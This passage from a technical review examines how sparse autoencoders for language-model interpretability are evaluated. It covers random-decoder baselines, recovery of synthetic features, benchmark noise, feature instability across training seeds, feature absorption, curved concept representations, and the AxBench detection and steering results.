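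Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The next table combines their results with the formula above. Its first row uses random directions spread evenly over the space, as the soft-frozen runs did. The frozen decoder in the earlier table instead used random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

| Largest turn allowed | Best cosine with a target | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
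|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18° | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26° | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37° | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Explained variance rises each time the directions are allowed to turn further. Editing improves most with the first 18 degrees and then levels off, so successful editing does seem to require learned directions. Single-feature probing shows no such pattern, and random directions that never move score slightly higher than those that can turn by 37 degrees. The freedom to turn can't explain the probing result, so the argument against probing is the strongest of the three.

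A likely reason is the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. The same selection effect occurs in the search for the best face unit.

The calculation also applies to ordinary training. After a tenth of the training steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 0.82 of the variance, close to its final 0.86, while its decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting positions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can have a learned component of 0.6, which is large in a space where unrelated directions have cosines near 0.02. This weighs against Korznikov and colleagues' interpretation of the result as "lazy training", in which tiny adjustments to random directions produce most of the reconstruction.

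### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. The autoencoders matched the data, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

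In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. TopK recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

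A few features can account for much of the variance partly because some features are active far more often than others. In this distribution, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent produce about 99 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of the input while missing nearly all the rare features, which are often the ones people care about.

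In the other version of the test, all features were equally common, so frequency cannot explain the results. The same three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to find them. Explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had missed the features.

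It is hard to know how far this carries over to language models. The artificial features were independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder. But their test had one active feature for every five dimensions, while their autoencoders for Gemma had one for every 14, so interference may be less severe in Gemma. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to full training as those of the other designs.

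The recovery criterion is also stricter than detection requires. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine similarity of 0.68 to its target would count as a failure, although it could still detect the target fairly reliably.

### Tests that random versions fail

Some tests do separate learned features from random ones. Klotz and colleagues used human-labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes to compare trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Features from both controls matched the labels clearly less well.

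The separation was even sharper in the test with edited images, where both controls scored close to zero. The score adds up how often the features matched to an added attribute switch on and how often those matched to the removed attribute switch off, and subtracts changes in the wrong direction. If an edit replaces a plain belly with a striped one, for example, the "striped" features might switch on in 40 per cent of the pictures and the "plain" ones switch off in 30 per cent, for a score of 0.7.

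Older measures failed this check. CLIP features had scored much better than neurons on the measure of how focused a unit is. Averaged over all features, however, that score barely differed between trained, untrained and random versions. Its designers meant it for single units, so averaging it may be unfair. Another measure, which records whether similar images remain neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

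Chance matches between features and labels also raise the score somewhat, since the untrained autoencoder's score rose with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size before comparing dictionaries.

Klotz and colleagues' controls are easier to beat than those of Korznikov and colleagues, because no part of an untrained autoencoder has learned anything. They did not test a soft-frozen autoencoder, whose encoder is trained freely and whose directions are partly learned, and which might do much better on labelled and edited images.

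In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested a frozen decoder on a task in which the language model GPT-2 Small has to work out who receives something. Given "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the circuit for this task, meaning the parts of the network that solve it.

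The researchers took the activations $a_s$ from one sentence and $a_t$ from another that differed only in, say, the recipient's name. Replacing $a_s$ with $a_t$ changes the model's answer. The test is whether changing only a few features has the same effect. A program looks for at most $k$ features to remove or add so that the result is as close as possible to $a_t$:

$$\min_{R,A}\;\Big\lVert a_s-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i d_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i d_i-a_t\Big\rVert,\qquad |R|+|A|\le k$$

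Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its responses in the two sentences. $R$ contains the features to remove and $A$ those to add. The program does not need descriptions of the features, so an autoencoder can pass even if nobody can interpret it.

Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a reference dictionary. The direction for "Mary" was the average of the activations in which Mary was the recipient, minus the overall average. Swapping one such direction for another gave the same answer as full replacement more than 80 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders trained on sentences of this type did less well using two to six changes. They could edit the order of the names, but could edit the recipient only slightly.

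With a frozen random decoder, the autoencoders performed much worse still, probably because only a few features are changed. A name's vector is likely to be spread over many random directions, so changing a few of them moves the activations only a little. In the Paris test, by contrast, the program learns which features to copy from the whole dictionary and can use many at once.

This result counters the claim that random directions do as well as learned ones, but it also shows a weakness in ordinary sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders fully trained on general web text, as is usual, did only about as well as the frozen-decoder versions, and often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect.

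The comparison is not quite fair to the general-purpose autoencoders. They had to cover all kinds of text, while the frozen versions had trained on the sentences used in the test, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune any of them extensively. Still, on this task, learned directions showed a benefit only in autoencoders trained on the task itself.

### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Korznikov and colleagues computed their probing and editing scores with SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its scores. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds to measure noise. He also tracked the scores during training. For 35 autoencoders trained on artificial activations with known features, he compared the scores with the autoencoders' true quality.

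The table gives the smallest statistically reliable difference between two single runs, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation over the five repeats. The last column gives each score's rank correlation with how closely the decoder directions match the true features. A good score should have a high positive correlation.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
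| Probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Targeted perturbation, 500 features | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.086 | −0.64 |

Targeted perturbation switches off the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for similar classes. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, for example from data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features for that cue and measures how much of the bias disappears.

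The scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted perturbation both fell during training when the program switched off 500 features, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. When it switched off ten features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and targeted perturbation had no correlation with true quality. Chanin recommends using neither score.

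Single-feature probing does better, because it ranked better dictionaries higher on the artificial data. It therefore contains information about quality, even though a random dictionary can nearly match a trained one on real activations. But probing becomes uninformative when the classifier can use more features. With 16 features, classifiers for nearly every trained autoencoder detected single true features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average cosine between the autoencoders' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing with 113 datasets instead of five is much more precise, and can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004 when the classifier uses one feature.

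These noise levels are a rough guide to which gaps in the frozen-dictionary experiment are real. Chanin measured them at the same layer of the same model, but on a different autoencoder. The probing gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is too small to establish from one run of each method. The interpretability gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real, so full training probably did improve the features' scores slightly. The editing scores of 0.72 and 0.73 are effectively equal, because repeating the training changes such scores by 0.04 or 0.05.

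Chanin could not check auto-interpretability or causal editing against known features, because artificial activations come with no text to describe and no language model in which to edit a fact. The auto-interpretability score, which researchers use most often to call a feature interpretable, has therefore passed a test of repeatability but has not been shown to rise when an autoencoder finds more of the true features.

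## Stability across training runs and accuracy as detectors

If a feature is a property of the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should learn it too. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features by training two autoencoders and comparing their dictionaries.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

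Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 30,000 in the other. A program pairs each feature in the first dictionary with exactly one in the second, choosing the pairs that maximize the average cosine similarity. It does this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

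Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between training runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Most cosine similarities were either clearly high or clearly low, so a slightly different threshold would probably not change these figures much. Adding more runs matched more features, but slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the other eight.

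The rarest features recurred least, although some frequent ones also had no match in another run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, but longer training increased the overlap. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier work had reported more than 90 per cent overlap for GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries from ReLU autoencoders.

A good description doesn't guarantee that a second training run would produce the same feature. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description got a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, and features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average.

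As in sparse coding, the objective is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, and found that dictionaries trained on more data were closer to that of the full run. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction and single-feature probing were already close to the full run with the smaller amounts of data, and descriptions sometimes scored higher with less data. A researcher therefore could not tell from these scores that most of the features would not recur. Two runs on the full data would presumably disagree as well, so the 29 per cent should not be judged against a maximum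 of 100.

Recurrence is also a fairly weak requirement. It rules out an accident of the seed, but a recurring feature may still reflect nothing that the network has learned. For example, the feature for the word "papers" in an untrained network would probably turn up in every run, because it comes from the text.

### Bigger dictionaries, smaller pieces

The features also change with dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a "canonical" set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

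One test of completeness adds features from a dictionary of 1,536 features, one at a time, to a dictionary of 768 trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Most of the others were variants of features it already had.

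Some of these variants combined several smaller features. A dictionary can describe coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes, or with nine for combinations such as "blue square". If the dictionary is large enough to hold all nine, a sparsity penalty favours the combinations, just as it favoured whole faces over eyes and mouths.

Leask and colleagues looked for such blends by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts that they could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The Einstein feature may detect mentions of Einstein well even though it isn't a basic unit. Whether it is more useful than its parts depends on what the researcher wants to know.

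Splitting is often harmless for the same reason. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they cover the letter. Researchers usually test for a split by checking whether adding another feature to a classifier raises its F1 score by more than 0.03, and *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses this test.

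### The "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which they call absorption. It arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction $p$ and the word "short" by a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations are $p$ for "snake", which for simplicity has no direction of its own, and $p+c$ for "short". The table compares two autoencoders that both reconstruct these activations exactly.

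| Word | Autoencoder | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | Without absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| snake | With absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| short | With absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the decoder direction of the "short" feature is a blend of $p$ and $c$, so this feature alone can rebuild the word. The other feature must then switch off for "short". A simple encoder can do this with the weights $p-c$, which give a weighted sum of 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The penalty is lower and the reconstruction is just as good, so training favours absorption even though the other feature then misses "short".

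This resembles the way sparse coding merged the texture and the tint because they always appeared together. Here the broader concept also appears without the narrower one, so it keeps its own feature, though that feature has exceptions.

In an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature tracks words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't respond to "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear classifier on the activations correctly identifies its first letter. Another feature responds instead, and the examples that activate it most strongly are variants of "short".

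That second feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it responds to "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature normally does, so it contributes roughly as much of the S direction as the main feature normally would. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect once they had removed the S component from its direction.

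They reproduced the problem with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the second could occur only with the first, absorption affected only those two. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. Changing the sparsity did not solve it. Autoencoders with few active features tended to have first-letter features with high precision but low recall, and those with many active features tended to have the reverse.

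The description test cannot reveal a gap like this. Hierarchies are very common in language; for example, every poodle is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses such as tracking bias or deceptive behaviour in a model, where a feature with unknown exceptions could give false reassurance.

### When the data leave a choice

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, given enough of them, determine its parameters. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the idea to agreement between runs. If $D$ and $D'$ are the dictionaries from two runs and $f$ and $f'$ their encoders, there should be a reordering $\Pi$ of the features, possibly with changes of sign, for which

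$$\lVert f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\rVert\le\epsilon_z\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert\le\epsilon_D$$

with small $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$, for practically every input $x$. This says nothing about whether the features are the network's own. But if two runs disagree, at least one of them has missed whatever true features there may be.

More data alone cannot guarantee that training runs learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the features from a full run and a reduced one converge as data grows, but the proof assumes that the best solution is unique up to order and that training finds it. With some data, the best solution is not unique. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

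A dictionary can be identical across training runs without determining which features respond to an input. Suppose it has four features in a plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the input has length 1 and lies at 45 degrees. An autoencoder allowed to use two features can rebuild the input from the outer pair, with a coefficient of 0.71 each, or from the inner pair, with 0.52 each. Two runs could therefore activate entirely different features on the same input, and a person would describe those features differently.

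A condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, excludes this. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sparse code $z$, with a small $\delta$. In other words, a code and its reconstruction must have about the same length. In the example, subtracting the inner code from the outer one gives (0.71, −0.52, −0.52, 0.71). This is not zero, yet its reconstruction is, which violates the first inequality for any $\delta$ below 1.

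Checking the condition for every combination of features is infeasible in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that arise from pairs of codes in the data, and prove that this makes the codes nearly identifiable. They then built two modified versions of the TopK design. One change keeps the largest responses by absolute value, so a feature can be active with a negative coefficient, as a filter could in gain-shape k-means. Both versions reconstructed better and were more stable than the standard design.

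### Concepts that form a curve

The problem may also come from treating every concept as a direction. Suppose a network represents the months as twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with January at 0. Two training runs each learn three features in the plane of that circle.

| Run | The feature points towards | Months with a positive coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| First | January | October to April |
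| First | May | February to August |
| First | September | June to December |
| Second | March | December to June |
| Second | July | April to October |
| Second | November | August to February |

Either dictionary can rebuild every month exactly from at most two features. For example, the first run represents March as January plus May, while the second needs only its March feature. The average L1 penalty over the year is the same for both, so the objective doesn't favor either run. The closest features from different runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the runs share no features. Both sets of features lie in the same plane, and all six descriptions would be true, but none of the features is *the* representation of a season.

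*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports such curved sets in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. The model also uses them, since moving its activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of its answers.

An autoencoder can capture a curved set with a small group of features that are all active along the whole curve, or cover it with features that each respond to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, in which some stretches were divided more finely than necessary and others were represented several times. On artificial data with known curves, the clean solution appeared only in a narrow range of sparsity, around four active features per input. They suggest that training runs disagree partly because different sets of features can cover the same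 curve equally well.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested a related explanation on data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but not the 20. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of this debate, features that change with the seed carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in low-dimensional spaces that do recur. The instability is therefore less of a problem for reconstruction than for interpreting the list of features, because unstable features can make up more than half of it.

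Geometry also determines whether a single feature can detect a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples. They prove that one ReLU unit can separate these examples from everything else only if a flat boundary can, which requires that no weighted average of the examples equals a weighted average of non-examples.

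A single unit that computes $\max(0, wx+b)$ cannot detect "mild" weather without false alarms if the network places cold, mild and hot at −1, 0 and 1 on a straight line. To respond to mild, the unit must have $b>0$. But the weighted sums for cold and hot average to $b$, so at least one of them is also positive. Two units can detect mild together, one responding above −0.5 and the other below 0.5, because only mild activates both. If the line bends, so that the three points are at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), one unit is enough, because a threshold on the second coordinate separates mild from the other two. A single feature can therefore detect one stretch of a curve, but it cannot both detect the whole curve and tell its values apart.

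TopK can also cause misses, because it sets a feature to zero, even if its weighted sum is positive, when enough other features score higher on that input.

### Naming the concept first

Another test starts with a concept and compares how well a single feature and an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations detect it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this test in two sizes of Gemma 2 for 500 concepts, taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in these models. For each concept, a language model wrote both texts that contained it and difficult counterexamples, which used a related word in another sense.

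The score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher response than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier on the activations | 0.940 |
| Language model asked whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
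| One autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| One autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

The score of 0.695 is surprisingly low, since each feature had to detect the concept named in its own description. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the feature instead closed about nine tenths of the gap to the linear classifier. Most of the failure therefore came from the descriptions, or from matching them to the wrong features, rather than from a lack of useful features in the dictionary. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

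However, the word-count classifier did about as well as the best single feature. It relies on statistical quirks in text written by a language model, so this benchmark cannot easily show whether a feature detects a concept or just the vocabulary associated with it.

The ordinary classifier's AUROC of 0.94 is also less impressive when the concept is rare. In the two-curve model from the face experiments, it corresponds to a separation of 2.2 standard deviations. If one text in 100 contains the concept, a threshold that finds half of those texts would have a precision of about 27 per cent, so even this classifier would fall below the minimum that Gale and colleagues suggested for an object detector. When Wu and colleagues added enough negative examples to make the concepts this rare, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same, and the features chosen by description still did poorly.

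Combining several features in one classifier might help where ordinary classifiers struggle. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They used sparse probes with 16 or 128 features.

One test measured whether adding the autoencoder classifiers to five standard methods improved results. For each task, the program picked the method with the best validation score, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the options and once without. In ordinary conditions, it picked an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without them. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, adding them did not improve the average score. When the training set contained wrong labels, they did no better than logistic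 regression in a direct comparison.

The result for scarce data is the most surprising, because sparse coding had helped most on small photographs when labels were few, and features that already resembled concepts should help a classifier learn from few examples. But Kantamneni and colleagues compared the features with classifiers trained directly on the activations, which contain all the information in the features.

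The autoencoder classifiers also often transferred less well to changed inputs. In one task, they had to recognise the phrase "living room" and were tested on sentences in a different language from the training sentences. Of the eight features chosen for this task, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant description improved transfer on this task and on one of the other two examined. The descriptions thus made it possible to identify and remove a misleading feature.

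### The reply about steering

*AxBench* also tested steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615, and autoencoder features scored 0.165. Choosing the features with labelled examples had greatly improved detection, but it lowered the steering score slightly, to 0.157.

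Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the way the features were labeled made this result unfair to sparse autoencoders. They matched features with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how well each feature's activity in a post predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs after filtering. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

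One of the filters measured whether a feature affected the model's output. Removing this filter made only a modest difference, so most features selected for predicting a tag also caused the model to write about that topic. This is good evidence that the features' labels describe more than a correlation.

The comparison with *AxBench* has a weakness, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on the dictionary's features. They dropped tags without a good feature, while *AxBench* drew its concepts from existing descriptions and kept the poor matches. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler. The reply shows that a dictionary contains some well-behaved features that can be found with labelled data, but not that a feature will be available for a concept chosen in advance. It also doesn't change the results on detection.

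### Concepts nobody named in advance

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but think they concern the wrong tasks. Detection, steering and removing knowledge all start with a known concept, for which a researcher can collect examples and train a classifier. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict clicks and learn that surprise does. Surprise is a familiar idea, but someone who hadn't thought of it wouldn't have trained a classifier for it.

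The faults described above matter less for this purpose, because a researcher can check a proposed concept with fresh labels. A feature that has gaps or depends on the seed can still suggest a good concept.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with only 128 features on numerical representations of 137,154 Reddit posts about ChatGPT. They removed 42 features that were generic, rare or off topic. The remaining features included ones for seeking mental-health support from ChatGPT and for becoming emotionally attached to it. Posts on both topics began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and a monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by that October.

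To measure these trends, Dai and colleagues had a language model read every post and decide whether it matched each feature's description, rather than using the features themselves as detectors. They then counted the matches. They also considered k-means and principal components as alternatives, and describe their approach as independent of the algorithm. Its success is therefore evidence for unsupervised discovery in general, and only partly for sparse autoencoders.

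Autoencoders used for discovery can also miss concepts. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics that one of the creators of *AxBench* wrote in 2026, raises this objection in its notes. A dictionary has a fixed size, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds a model's most common or most general concepts. If a concept is missing, the researcher can't tell without training again whether the network lacks it or the autoencoder missed it. The notes estimate that retraining one large public collection of autoencoders would cost more than $200,000 in computing. The differences between seeds support the objection, since even eight further runs would leave about a third of one run's features unmatched.

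Repeated training is more practical for small networks. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They trained four autoencoders with different seeds and looked for features that matched physical quantities such as brightness. They found candidates in one set of events, tested them on another, and drew conclusions only from patterns that recurred across the runs.

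Features matching several physical quantities were stable across training runs and accurate as detectors, but removing them hardly changed the network's estimates of direction. An inaccurate reconstruction can't explain this, because replacing the activations with the autoencoder's output moved the estimates by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees for replacing them with a constant. The network contained information about these quantities, but the part that computes direction barely used it. A new output, trained on the same activations to predict the size of the error in each estimate, did depend on the brightness features.
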